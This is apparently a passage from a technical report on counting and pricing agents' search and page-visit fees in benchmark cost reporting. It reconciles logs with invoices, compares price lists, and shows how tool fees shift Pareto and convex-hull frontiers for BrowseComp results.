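The first column of numbers shows how many searches belong in the agent's cost. The second is the total an operator gets by counting entries named "search" in the tool log. The third is the total from adding up every search and query recorded anywhere, without checking who paid or whether there was a charge.

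| Event | Correct count | Entries named "search" | Every recorded query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent makes a hosted search | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. A hosted search ends in an error | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. The agent opens a page through the provider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The agent sends the vendor five queries in one call | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5. The agent repeats a query and gets the saved results | 0 | 1 | 1 |
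| 6. The agent's script sends the vendor three queries | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7. A sub-agent's query times out after the vendor has charged for it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. The scaffold retries the query | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9. The main log repeats the entry for event 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10. The agent makes a hosted search to check its draft | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11. The grader sends the vendor three queries in one call | 0 | 1 | 3 |
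| **Total** | **12** | **6** | **18** |

The correct tool fee is 12 cents. Counting log entries gives 6 cents, and counting every query gives 18 cents. If the run's token cost was 30 cents, the correct total cost is 42 cents, while the two wrong methods give 36 and 48 cents.

Event 10 is the only call identified in the log as verification. Counting entries named "search" misses it because it was a hosted search, so checking would look free in this run even though the agent paid for it.

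The operator can now compare the log with the two invoices.

| Invoice | Searches charged | Agent's searches | Grader's searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 2 | 2 (events 1 and 10) | 0 |
| Search vendor | 13 | 10 (events 4, 6, 7 and 8) | 3 (event 11) |

The invoices show 15 searches, but three were the grader's, so the correct count is 12. The model provider's invoice is for 32 cents, with 30 cents for tokens and 2 cents for hosted searches. To get the all-in cost, the operator should add only the agent's 10 cents in outside vendor fees, for a total of 42 cents. Adding all 12 cents of search fees would count the hosted searches twice and give 44 cents.

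Comparing each invoice separately is important because errors can cancel in a total. Suppose the operator missed the three queries in the agent's script and mistakenly charged the grader's three to the agent. The count would still be 12, but the log would contain only ten queries to the search vendor, while the vendor's invoice would show 13.

Invoices usually cover a day or a month and mix many runs together. Giving each configuration its own API key, and the grader another, separates their usage so it can be compared. It is best to compare search counts before dollars, because free allowances and discounts change the amount due but not the number of searches the agent made.

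The token part of the bill may be harder to match to the logs. *NatureBench* (2026) reports the cost of coding agents on 90 scientific tasks, with web search switched off. For five of the ten models in its cost table, the logs had incomplete counts of output tokens, so the researchers estimated them from the length of the agent's text. They also left out some charges they couldn't recover from the logs, including fees for storing cached text and OpenAI's higher prices for very long inputs. If the provider lists searches on a separate line, as OpenAI does, the operator can check the search count even if the token charges don't match.

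## Choosing a price for each call

The worked log in the previous section contained 12 paid searches. They cost 12 cents at one cent each, but only 0.6 cents at the lowest price used in the studies below. The run's tokens cost 30 cents, so its all-in cost could be 30.6 cents or 42 cents, depending only on the price chosen for each search.

An operator can price a call at the amount the vendor billed, the vendor's public list price, or one standard price for every agent. If the operator runs the search index, the price can be the cost of running it, or zero. The right choice depends on who will use the figure. Someone checking a research budget needs the amount billed, while someone choosing an agent for a product needs an estimate of what they would pay.

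### From counts to a total

Whichever price the operator chooses, the all-in cost is the token cost plus the fees for each tool, calculated as the number of calls, counted in the vendor's billing unit, times the price per call. Each tool needs its own price because an agent may search far more often than it opens pages, or the reverse.

Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, apply the formula to agents that attempt the same question up to eight times in parallel. Another agent then reads the attempts and writes a final answer. The cost of a question is

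*c* = *c*<sub>r</sub> + *c*<sub>t</sub> + *c*<sub>a</sub>, where *c*<sub>t</sub> = *g*<sub>s</sub>*n*<sub>s</sub> + *g*<sub>v</sub>*n*<sub>v</sub>

The first term, *c*<sub>r</sub>, is the token cost of the attempts, and *c*<sub>a</sub> is the cost of combining them. The tool fee, *c*<sub>t</sub>, is the number of searches *n*<sub>s</sub> times the price per search *g*<sub>s</sub>, plus the number of page visits *n*<sub>v</sub> times the price per visit *g*<sub>v</sub>.

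One of their tests uses BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching. GLM-4.7-Flash, a cheap open-weight model, averaged 59.0 searches and 11.4 page visits per attempt. At their prices of 0.05 cents per search and 0.083 cents per visit, the tool fee is 2.95 + 0.95 = 3.9 cents per attempt, or about 31 cents for eight attempts.

### What published price lists charge

| Price list | 1,000 searches | 1,000 pages | Basis |
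|---|---|---|---|
| Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Maze* | $0.50 | $0.83 | A vendor's price page |
| Lee and colleagues, live web | $0.50 | $0.83 | The same vendor's price page |
| Lee and colleagues, fixed set of documents | $0 | $0 | No outside vendor |
| Liu and colleagues | $1 | $1 | An average from their own runs |
| Hazy Research | $10 | Not listed | A price for one vendor, Tavily |

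Yen and colleagues introduced SLIM, a scaffold with separate tools for searching and for opening pages. The only tool vendor among their price sources is Firecrawl, which sells web scraping, but their agents searched Google through Serper and read pages with Crawl4AI, free software that the researchers ran themselves. The two tool prices are therefore estimates of what the calls would cost to buy, not of what the team paid.

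Liu and colleagues used two search services, Google's Custom Search API and Serper, and two page readers, Jina and Crawl4AI. They replaced the separate prices with a single rate of $0.001 per search or page visit.

The highest search price is 20 times the lowest, but the calls may return different things, so vendors' prices for the same service may not differ by that much. The search tool that Yen and colleagues built for some of their comparison agents fetches all ten pages that each search finds. At their prices, one search and ten fetches cost 0.05 + 10 × 0.083 = 0.88 cents, or $8.80 per 1,000 searches. A vendor that charged $10 per 1,000 searches and returned the text of ten pages with each one would cost only slightly more.

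The effect on an agent's total cost can still be large. Liu and colleagues tested an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. It averaged 14.24 searches and 1.36 page visits per question, at a reported average cost of 9.9 cents. At their rate, these calls account for 1.6 cents, which leaves 8.3 cents for tokens. The table shows the recalculated cost at the other prices.

| Prices used | Tool fees | All-in cost | Fees as a share of the total |
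|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8.3 cents | 0% |
| Yen and colleagues | 0.8 cents | 9.2 cents | 9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.6 cents | 9.9 cents | 16% |
| Hazy Research, searches only | 14.2 cents | 22.6 cents | 63% |

This agent's total differs by about 8% between the two lower price lists, but using the highest list more than doubles it.

With cheaper models, even the lowest tool prices can make up a large share of the cost. When Yen and colleagues ran SLIM with GLM-4.7 Flash on BrowseComp, it made 51.8 tool calls and cost 4.9 cents per question. Their main results don't separate searches from pages, but the fees must lie between 2.6 cents, if every call was a search, and 4.3 cents, if every call was a page. That is 53% to 88% of the reported cost. With OpenAI's o3, which costs about 29 times as much per input token, SLIM made 75.9 calls and cost $1.25 per question, and fees were at most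 5% of that.

An operator who tests only expensive models can therefore set the price of a search without much care. If the leaderboard also includes cheap models, the search price can matter more than the token price and should be chosen just as carefully.

### The amount billed

The amount billed is the right figure for reporting what an evaluation cost, because it is what somebody paid. An operator can check it against an invoice, and it includes charges that a price list might miss, such as retries.

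The amount billed is less useful for comparing agents, because it also depends on the buyer's contract and on how much else the buyer searched for that month. Suppose a vendor gives each customer 1,000 free searches a month and charges one cent for each one after that. The agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro would make about 18,000 searches across all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, which would cost about $170, or 0.94 cents per search. A pilot on 70 questions would use 997 searches and cost nothing, even though the agent would behave the same way in both tests.

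A free allowance can also favour whichever configuration the operator tests first. If two configurations each make 1,000 searches in the same month, the first uses up the allowance and the second incurs $10 in fees. The operator could split the discount between them, but each share would still depend on how many configurations the operator tested that month.

Prepaid plans cause a similar problem. If a plan costs $50 for 50,000 searches, a team that uses them all pays 0.1 cents per search, while a team that buys the plan for one run of 18,000 searches pays 0.28 cents. Both figures correctly reflect what a team spent, but a new user can't predict their own cost from either.

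Token costs show the same difference between list and billed prices. In the four-turn research run described earlier, the full-price token cost is 44% too high for anyone who uses the cache. An operator can measure this gap by recording both usage and charges. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate a web browser for simulated users, logs the tokens and API cost of every model call. Tool logs should likewise record the number of calls and the amount charged separately, so that a discount doesn't hide how much the agent searched.

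Other users of the same model can usually get a cache discount on tokens if their scaffold is built to use it, so the discount belongs in the estimate of their cost. A search price that one laboratory negotiated with a vendor is different because it may not be available to anyone else.

### The public list price

Anyone can look up a list price, and a new customer would probably pay it. Readers can also use it to check the arithmetic without seeing the operator's invoices. These are strong reasons to use list prices in a leaderboard that helps people choose agents.

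Vendors often publish several prices. An independent search vendor may charge less per search on larger plans, and the price of hosted search may depend on the model or the version of the tool. The operator has to choose a plan and state which one. The pay-as-you-go price is usually the best choice for a public board, because readers can get it without committing to a particular volume. If the vendor offers only monthly plans, the operator can use the price per search of the smallest plan that would cover the benchmark.

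The operator should also keep the vendor's billing unit. Converting a fee per request into a fee per query requires an average number of queries per request, which varies between agents. If a vendor charges one cent per request, an agent that sends five queries per request pays 0.2 cents per query, while one that sends them singly pays one cent. Charging both agents the average would remove the first agent's saving.

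Another difficulty is that some fees, such as the one for OpenAI's older search tool with certain models, cover the tokens in the search results. Suppose one tool costs 1 cent per search and returns 5,000 tokens that the model provider bills as input, while another costs 2.5 cents with the tokens included. If the model reads the results once, a search with the first tool costs 2 cents in total with a model priced at $2 per million input tokens, and 6 cents with one priced at $10 per million. The two tools cost the same at $3 per million. Above that price, the tool with the lower fee costs more overall, so a list of fees alone does not show which tool is cheaper.

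For hosted search, the operator should take the search fee and the token price from the same provider on the same date. Anthropic and OpenAI list both in their documentation, so it is easy to avoid a mismatch at the time of the run, though correcting one later is hard.

### One standard price for every agent

With a standard price per call, two agents' tool fees differ only if they make different numbers of calls, which may be what researchers comparing search strategies want. Liu and colleagues studied how accuracy changes as an agent gets more tool calls, and they chose a single rate to standardise billing. If some runs had used a cheaper service than others, the lower fees could have looked like an effect of the strategy.

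The disadvantage is that an agent's accuracy may depend partly on its search service. Suppose one scaffold pays 0.05 cents per search for plain lists of links and another pays one cent per search for relevant passages. Charging both 0.1 cents would double the first scaffold's fees and cut the second's by 90%, but the second would keep any accuracy it gained from the better results. Developers could then improve their leaderboard position by switching to the most expensive search available.

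A reasonable rule is to standardise prices only where users could swap one service for another. Several vendors sell access to Google's results, and a scaffold can usually switch between them by replacing an API key and some code, so a standard price is fair. Search hosted by the model's provider is harder to separate from the model, and users who choose it pay that provider's fee, so the provider's list price is more informative.

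The standard also needs a separate price for pages, because pages and searches cost different amounts and the mix of calls varies by task. At the prices Yen and colleagues used, a page costs 66% more than a search. Lee and colleagues found that GLM-4.7-Flash searched about five times for each page it visited on BrowseComp. On HealthBench-Hard, where the agent writes long answers to medical questions, it made 7.9 searches and 9.0 page visits. At Yen and colleagues' prices, pages account for 24% of the tool fee on BrowseComp and 65% on HealthBench-Hard. A price list like Hazy Research's, which includes searches but not pages, would omit a larger share of the tool calls on the medical benchmark.

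Page fees matter even more for scaffolds that open every search result. Search-o1, which Yen and colleagues compared with SLIM, fetches and summarises each one before continuing. With GLM-4.7 Flash, it made 155.3 calls and cost 15.9 cents per BrowseComp question. If it fetched ten pages after every search, page fees came to about 11.7 cents, nearly three quarters of the total.

An operator should fix the standard price before the runs begin. An average taken afterwards, like that of Liu and colleagues, works for a finished study. But on a growing leaderboard, a new agent that opened very long pages would raise the average and therefore the published costs of every earlier agent.

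### A self-run index, and a price of zero

Some benchmarks replace the web with a fixed set of documents. BrowseComp-Plus takes questions from BrowseComp but has agents search a local collection of 100,195 documents. Every agent searches the same material, whereas live web results can change between tests. Lee and colleagues set the tool fee for this benchmark to zero because no search vendor is involved. With GLM-4.7-Flash, an attempt made 23.1 searches and opened 2.0 documents, which would have cost 1.3 cents at their prices for the live web.

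A fee of zero is correct as a statement of what a vendor charged. It slightly understates the cost of the search, because somebody has to run the index. Lee and colleagues use a retrieval model with eight billion parameters, which turns each query into a list of numbers and finds the documents whose numbers are closest. That takes computing time. The running cost of a search can be estimated as

price per search = hourly cost of the machine ÷ searches per hour

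Suppose the machine costs $4 an hour. If it handles 20,000 searches in that hour, they cost $0.20 per 1,000. If it handles only 400, they cost $10 per 1,000. The operator therefore has to report how busy the machine was. The number of searches per hour also depends on how many agents the operator runs at once, which has nothing to do with how good any one agent is.

If the machine would be running anyway, the marginal cost of a search is mostly electricity. A search that used 360 joules (0.0001 kilowatt-hours) would cost 0.0015 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which almost any leaderboard could treat as zero. Hazy Research's IPW tool records a model's energy use separately from its dollar cost, and a leaderboard could do the same for a local search index.

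The cost of building the index doesn't belong in the price of each call, because it is incurred only once, however many searches follow. Readers who plan to build their own index will still want to know that cost.

Whether zero is a useful price depends on where the reader will use the agent. A company that wants an agent to search its own files will run an index much like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, so a price near zero is about right. A company that wants the agent to search the live web must buy searches. For that reader, the operator can add a hypothetical fee by multiplying the 23.1 searches by a vendor's price. This estimate is rough because the agent might search more or less often on the live web. With the same model, Lee and colleagues counted 59.0 searches per attempt on BrowseComp.

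Both Princeton studies price web page reads at a vendor's rate, although the researchers ran the page reader themselves. Lee and colleagues also ran the index for the fixed collection, but they count searches of it as free. The difference is defensible, since vendors sell page reading and most users would have to buy it or maintain a scraper, while the fixed collection exists only for the benchmark. But their summary charts plot accuracy against cost averaged over six benchmarks, and only five of those include tool fees, so the average cost is lower than it would be if every search had a price.

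A price of zero suits tools that only read the agent's own records better. In the same study, the agent that combines the eight attempts can search their logs and read selected steps. Lee and colleagues note that these tools avoid outside service fees. The text they return still uses tokens, which are included in *c*<sub>a</sub> in the formula.

### Prices that are too high

A retail price is too high when the agent's users would not pay it. For example, they would not pay it for searches that a scaffold answers from its own saved results. A large company that buys searches in bulk would not pay it either, so it should substitute its own price when it uses a leaderboard to plan spending.

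An operator can also count the same charge twice with bundled tokens, as with hosted search. If the fee covers the text of the results, but the harness also counts that text's tokens at the model's input price, the reported cost will include tokens that the provider didn't bill.

Some charges exist only because the test is artificial. *PersonaCUABench* lets the agent ask the user up to five questions, and a language model plays the user. Li and colleagues have to budget for the tokens in each answer, but in real use a person would answer, and no model provider would charge for the reply. Adding the simulated user's tokens to the agent's cost would make asking a question look more expensive than it is. Answering also takes the user's time and attention, which a dollar figure doesn't measure.

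### Prices that are too low

Zero is not a realistic price for a call if the free service can't support the user's normal volume. One HAL run hit a rate limit at DuckDuckGo. A user with a few questions a day might never reach such a limit, but a user with thousands would need a paid service. The limit may also have affected the run's accuracy, because an agent that can't search has to answer from what it already has.

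A board could mark runs that used a free, limited search service and show a second total for them at the price of a paid alternative. That total would be an estimate, since the paid service might return different results. The board should also report how many searches failed because of the limit. If many failed, rerunning the agent with paid search would be better than adjusting its cost.

Pricing tokens too low makes search fees look more important than they are. Yen and colleagues leave cached tokens out of their cost because, they argue, long-running agents reread so much cached text, and Lee and colleagues follow the same rule. But even at a discount, rereading adds up over a long run. Suppose a conversation grows steadily to 65,000 tokens over 70 turns, roughly the averages that Lee and colleagues report for GLM-4.7-Flash on BrowseComp. The model reads about 2.3 million tokens, of which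 only 65,000 are new. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, rereading them costs about 3.4 times as much as reading the new ones.

The rule therefore leaves out most of the input cost in this example. It also overstates tool fees' share of the total, including the 53% to 88% calculated above for SLIM with GLM-4.7 Flash. An operator who adds tool fees to a leaderboard should include cached reads in the token cost at the provider's price.

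### Publishing the price list

For most public leaderboards, the best main figure is the list price of the service that each configuration used, without free allowances or private discounts. It is close to what a new user would pay, and anyone can check it. A board for researchers may prefer one standard price if it aims to compare how agents search rather than what they cost to deploy. Either kind of board can show the other figure in a second column, since both figures use the same call counts.

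The price list itself should be public, with enough detail for a reader to find the same price or replace it.

| Entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Vendor, product and plan | One vendor may sell searches at several prices |
| Billing unit | A fee per request and a fee per query give different totals |
| What a call returns | Links, passages and whole pages are not equivalent |
| Treatment of result tokens | The fee may include them, or the model provider may bill them |
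| Price and date | Vendors change their prices |
| Allowances and discounts | The reader may not qualify for them |

Price tables often lack dates, including those from Yen and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Hazy Research. The first two use the same tool prices, although they appeared in different years. The vendor may not have changed its prices, or the later team may have reused the earlier figures. A date beside each price would have shown which.

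Kapoor and colleagues say that frequent price changes make costs hard to track, so a price per search should be as easy to update as HAL's token prices. When a vendor changes its fee, the operator can recalculate every affected row from the saved counts, or keep all the old figures and label them with the old date. Applying the new fee only to new runs would make agents that searched equally often appear to have different search costs.

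When a vendor changes its billing unit, as Google did in moving from prompts to queries, the operator needs counts in the new unit as well as the new price. If a vendor withdraws a service, there is no current price. The operator can either keep the last list price with its date and mark the row as no longer reproducible at that cost, or rerun the agent with a service that is still on sale.

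## Recomputing the Pareto frontier with tool fees included

With one price for every call, the all-in cost of a question is

*C* = *T* + *np*

where *T* is the token cost, *n* is the number of calls and *p* is the price per call. On a chart of cost against *p*, each configuration is a straight line that starts at its token cost and rises more steeply the more calls it makes. A token-only leaderboard shows the order of these lines at *p* = 0. Adding tool fees moves the comparison to a higher price, and the order changes only if two lines cross on the way.

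### When a fee can change the order

Two configurations, X and Y, cost the same when *T*<sub>X</sub> + *n*<sub>X</sub>*p* = *T*<sub>Y</sub> + *n*<sub>Y</sub>*p*. Solving for *p* gives the *break-even price*:

*p*\* = (*T*<sub>X</sub> − *T*<sub>Y</sub>) ÷ (*n*<sub>Y</sub> − *n*<sub>X</sub>)

The result is positive only if the configuration with the higher token cost makes fewer calls. A configuration with a lower token cost and fewer calls is cheaper at any price per call. The table assumes that X is more accurate than Y, so if X is also cheaper, it "dominates" Y, and Y drops off the Pareto frontier.

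| X's token cost | X's calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Fewer | X dominates Y at every price |
| Higher | More | Y is cheaper at every price, so neither dominates |
| Higher | Fewer | X dominates Y above the break-even price |
| Lower | More | X dominates Y below the break-even price |

If searches and pages have separate prices, the first two results hold for every combination of prices only when X makes fewer calls to both tools or more calls to both. Otherwise there is no single break-even price, because a higher page price can offset a lower search price.

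An operator can find every price at which a frontier changes by computing the break-even price for each pair of configurations. Thirteen configurations make 78 pairs, few enough to compute in a spreadsheet. This assumes that the agents make the same calls whatever the price, which is reasonable for a finished run.

### Re-pricing the BrowseComp results

Liu and colleagues published enough data to recompute the frontier with tool fees included for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. The model's accuracy figures are old, since it dates from 2025, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models. Their plain agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. A second version adds Budget Tracker, a short note after each tool response with the number of calls used and remaining. Their full system, BATS, also plans its searches, checks its answers and keeps making new attempts until one of its budgets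 runs out.

Each agent had a limit on searches and an equal limit on page visits. The calls in the table are searches and page visits combined. The last column is the reported cost minus the study's fee of 0.1 cents per call.

| Agent | Limit | Accuracy | Calls | Reported cost | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 8.47 | 5.2¢ | 4.4¢ |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 15.10 | 8.0¢ | 6.5¢ |
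| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 15.60 | 9.9¢ | 8.3¢ |
| Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 9.57 | 6.8¢ | 5.8¢ |
| BATS | 100 | 24.6% | 100.9 | $1.10 | $1.00 |

The BATS figure is less certain than the others. Liu and colleagues round it to $1.1 and don't state whether it includes tool fees. The BATS costs in the table below are calculated as if it does. If it covers only tokens, they are about 10 cents too low, but correcting them wouldn't change any agent's place on the frontier.

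With the token costs separated, the totals at other prices follow directly.

| Agent | Free calls | 0.1¢ per call | 1¢ per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, limit 10 | 4.4¢ | 5.2¢ | 12.8¢ |
| Plain, limit 30 | 6.5¢ | 8.0¢ | 21.6¢ |
| Plain, limit 100 | 8.3¢ | 9.9¢ | 23.9¢ |
| Budget Tracker, limit 10 | 5.8¢ | 6.8¢ | 15.4¢ |
| BATS, limit 100 | 99.9¢ | 110.0¢ | 200.8¢ |

For these five rows, the Pareto frontier is the same at all three prices and at any other, so a leaderboard that counted only token costs would have shown the same frontier. Budget Tracker dominates the plain agent with a limit of 30 or 100 because it is more accurate, has a lower token cost, and makes fewer searches and page visits. The plain agent with a limit of 10 stays on the frontier because it is the cheapest, and BATS stays because it is the most accurate.

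It would still have given a poor idea of what BATS costs. Tool fees make up about 9% of the BATS total at 0.1 cents per call and about 50% at one cent. BATS costs 12 times as much as the plain agent with a limit of 100 when calls are free, and about 8 times as much at one cent per call. But the dollar gap grows from $0.92 to $1.77 per question, or from about $1,160 to about $2,240 over all 1,266 BrowseComp questions.

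The ratio falls because BATS spends more on tokens per call than the plain agent does, 0.99 cents compared with 0.53 cents. Fees make up half of an agent's bill when the price per call equals its token cost per call, so the plain agent reaches that point at a lower price. As the price per call rises, the ratio of the two agents' total costs approaches the ratio of their call counts, about 6.5.

Someone with a fixed budget should consider the cost difference in dollars. Moving from Budget Tracker to BATS adds 11.8 correct answers per 100 questions. Each extra correct answer costs about $8 if tool calls are free and about $16 if they cost one cent each.

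### Where the convex hull changes

The convex hull frontier is more sensitive to fees. Kapoor and colleagues include the origin in the hull, so to stay on it, the plain agent with a limit of 10 has to cost less than running Budget Tracker on about 80% of the questions and leaving the rest unanswered. Both options get 10.3% right. At a fee of 0.1 cents per call, the plain agent costs 5.2 cents per question and the partial Budget Tracker run costs 5.5. At one cent per call, the plain agent costs 12.8 cents and the partial run costs 12.4, so the plain agent drops off the hull.

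The break-even formula gives the price at which this happens if *T* and *n* are first divided by accuracy, which converts them to token cost and calls per correct answer.

| Agent | Token cost per correct answer | Calls per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, limit 10 | 42.26¢ | 82.23 |
| Budget Tracker, limit 10 | 45.65¢ | 74.77 |

The break-even price is (45.65 − 42.26) ÷ (82.23 − 74.77), or about 0.45 cents per call. The plain agent is therefore on the hull below about $4.50 per 1,000 calls and off it above that price. It is on the hull at Liu and colleagues' rate of $1 per 1,000 calls, but not at a hosted search fee of $10 per 1,000.

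The same method works further along the hull, where the operator compares an agent with a mixture of its two neighbours that has the same accuracy, using the mixture's average token cost and average number of calls.

Liu and colleagues round these agents' costs to a tenth of a cent, and because of that rounding alone, the true break-even price could be anywhere between about $3.40 and $5.70. Subtracting two similar numbers magnifies small errors, so leaderboards should calculate break-even prices from unrounded data.

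### A cheaper model that searches more

Adding tool fees can push an agent off the Pareto frontier only if it has a lower token cost but makes more calls than a competing agent. In Liu and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, very probably meets this condition when compared with Pro. With a limit of 100 calls, the plain agent made 31.3 calls per question on Flash and got 10.0% right, compared with 15.6 calls and 12.6% on Pro. Liu and colleagues suggest that Pro searches less because it already knows more.

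These Flash runs have no reported cost, so this calculation assumes that their tokens cost 2 cents per question. The break-even price is then (8.34 − 2) ÷ (31.29 − 15.60), or 0.40 cents per call. Flash is cheaper below about $4 per 1,000 calls, and above that Pro is both cheaper and more accurate. At one cent per call, Flash costs 33.3 cents per question and Pro 23.9. The result doesn't depend heavily on the assumption, since the break-even is $4.70 per 1,000 calls if Flash's tokens cost 1 cent per question and $2.80 if they cost 4 cents. The price of opening a page doesn't affect the comparison because both models opened an average of 1.36 pages.

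Flash would leave the frontier well before $4, however. The plain Pro agent with a limit of 10 is also slightly more accurate than Flash, and because it makes only 8.47 calls, it becomes cheaper than Flash at about $1 per 1,000 calls. A row leaves the frontier once any more accurate row becomes cheaper, and the first to do so may not be the most obvious comparison.

Adding Flash to the board, with its assumed token cost, also changes the convex hull.

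| Price per 1,000 calls | Pareto frontier | Convex hull frontier |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Flash; plain Pro, limit 10; Budget Tracker; BATS | Flash; Budget Tracker; BATS |
| $3 | Plain Pro, limit 10; Budget Tracker; BATS | Plain Pro, limit 10; Budget Tracker; BATS |
| $10 | Plain Pro, limit 10; Budget Tracker; BATS | Budget Tracker; BATS |

The plain Pro agent with a limit of 10 is on the hull at a fee of $3 but not at $0.50 or $10, so an operator who checked only the lowest and highest fees would miss it. Flash keeps it off the hull at low fees, and Budget Tracker does so at high fees.

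In Liu and colleagues' customer service test, tool fees could reverse which agent is cheaper, and calculating this doesn't require assuming a token cost for a missing row. Agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash handled requests to a simulated shop, with a limit of ten tool calls. The plain agent succeeded 47.8% of the time, using 6.29 calls and costing 2.64 cents. With Budget Tracker, the agent succeeded 55.5% of the time, using 5.38 calls and costing 2.72 cents. If those costs cover only tokens, Budget Tracker becomes cheaper as well as more accurate when tool fees exceed $0.88 per 1,000 calls. If they already include 0.1 cents per call, the break-even fee is about $1.90 per 1,000. A shop rarely pays a fee to look up its own orders, but a company that buys identity or credit checks could easily pay more than that.

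Some break-even prices are too high to matter. A version of BATS that kept old tool responses in the conversation made 99.0 calls instead of 100.9, but cost about $1.20 instead of $1.10. It would be cheaper only if the price were above roughly $50 per 1,000 calls, five times the highest search price considered here.

### Which configurations gain and lose

Agents that don't search cost the same at any search price, so raising that price makes them cheaper relative to agents that buy searches. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.3% of BrowseComp questions correctly. It would have the lowest cost per correct answer among the Pro agents above if it cost less than 2.7 cents per question when searches are free, or less than 7.6 cents when they cost one cent per call. It is much more competitive on BrowseComp-ZH, a similar benchmark in Chinese, where it scored 27.8% without tools and 31.5%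 as a plain search agent.

Small models that search a lot are the most likely to drop off the frontier when tool fees are included, because their low token cost puts them there. In Kapoor and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the dollar frontier in seven of nine benchmarks, more than any other model. Many of those benchmarks involve little or no paid search, so it would probably stay on the frontier in them. A similar result on a research benchmark would need checking.

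**Parallel sampling.** Running an agent eight times uses eight times as many tokens and tool calls, so it costs eight times as much as a single run, whatever the token prices and tool fees. Higher fees still make parallel sampling more expensive relative to methods that spend the extra money on reasoning. Combining the attempts may add only token costs, as in the method Lee and colleagues tested, and this slightly reduces the share of fees in the total.

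Liu and colleagues compared BATS with majority voting over parallel runs of a plain agent. On 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate for a given number of calls and also for a given cost at 0.1 cents per call. If the parallel agent needs both more calls and more money to reach the same accuracy, a price above 0.1 cents can only increase BATS's cost advantage. Publishing charts of accuracy against both calls and cost therefore settles the comparison at higher prices without a new experiment, but not at lower prices, where token cost counts for more.

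A configuration with lower token cost and fewer calls always wins if both configurations pay the same price per call, but it may not if their prices differ. Suppose Budget Tracker paid one cent per call for hosted search, and the plain agent with a limit of 100 bought searches elsewhere at 0.1 cents. Budget Tracker would cost 15.4 cents for 12.8% accuracy, and the plain agent 9.9 cents for 12.6%. Both would be on the frontier, although Budget Tracker dominates at any common price. A second cost column, calculated at a common price, would let readers see whether a low cost comes from a cheap search vendor or an economical agent.

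A given search fee raises an agent's total cost by a smaller percentage if the agent keeps all its earlier tool responses, because it then spends more on tokens per call. Liu and colleagues' agents keep only the latest response. The version of BATS that kept them all read 918,000 cached tokens per question, compared with 393,000 for the normal version.

### Error bars on the frontier

A frontier drawn through single points treats every difference in accuracy as real. On AstaBench, a set of scientific research benchmarks, the leaderboard determines dominance from full-precision averages and gives ties to the cheaper entry, according to *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026). This rule always produces a clear frontier, but a tiny difference in score or cost can decide which entries are on it. Two entries on its DS-1000 coding board have a score of 0.853 and cost 3.7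 and 5.2 cents per problem. If their full-precision scores were also tied and the cheaper entry made two more paid searches per problem, a fee of one cent per search would reverse their order.

Srinivasan and Menzies found that 27 of 35 steps along the accuracy–cost frontiers of seven benchmarks in HAL's data were statistically unresolved. They also give a lower limit on the accuracy gap a benchmark can resolve. Suppose two runs attempt the same *N* tasks and disagree on *m* of them, always in favour of the same run. If the runs were equally good, the probability of a split at least that one-sided would be 2 × (½)<sup>*m*</sup>. This is below 5% only when *m* is at least 6, so the accuracy gap must be at least 6/*N*, or 3.6 percentage points for GAIA's 165 questions.

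For BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the limit is about 0.5 points. Budget Tracker's 0.2-point lead over the plain agent with a limit of 100 is too small to resolve in a single run. It is safer to conclude that Budget Tracker costs less with no detectable loss of accuracy. BATS leads Budget Tracker by 11.8 points, which is far more than the likely sampling error.

The $4.50 break-even for the plain agent with a limit of 10 assumes that Budget Tracker's accuracy is exactly 12.8%. If its true accuracy were 11.8%, the plain agent would stay on the hull up to a fee of about $64 per 1,000 calls. At 13.8%, it would stay only up to about $0.06 per 1,000. Errors of this size are plausible, since Liu and colleagues report a spread of ±1.2 points over three runs of each agent at a limit of 100. With the published averages, the hull does change between low and high fees, but the data aren't precise enough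 to determine the fee at which it changes.

An operator can measure how much the frontier depends on the choice of questions with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats. For each resample, the operator recalculates every agent's accuracy, token cost and calls, then recomputes the frontier at each fee. The share of resamples in which a row is on the frontier is more informative than just whether it is on the original frontier. Drawing whole questions keeps each attempt's cost and result together, which matters if agents search most on the questions they fail.

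The bootstrap over questions won't capture all of the variation between repeated runs, which can be large. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 biological image analysis tasks, with three runs per task. Scores varied by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 40% of the pairings of agent and task. The next agent up the frontier from Codex cost about five times as much, but its average score was only 0.01 higher. A small search fee hardly matters at that step, because the results don't establish that the more expensive agent is better.

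### What a logarithmic axis shows

Agent costs often vary so much that a chart needs a logarithmic cost axis. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), the average cost of a run ranges from $0.22 to $65.91 across configurations, only four of which are on the frontier. The chart shows 95% bootstrap intervals for the scores. The costs cover only model calls, so any separate search fees would be extra.

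On this axis, a fee moves a point to the right by the logarithm of 1 + *np*/*T*. If an agent at each end of that range made 22 paid searches at one cent each, the fees would double the cost of the cheapest configuration and add 0.3% to the most expensive. Only the cheapest configuration's point would move visibly. The logarithmic axis therefore suits a leaderboard meant to show how fees affect cheap agents. However, it also makes BATS appear to move closer to the plain agent as fees rise, even though the difference in dollars almost doubles.

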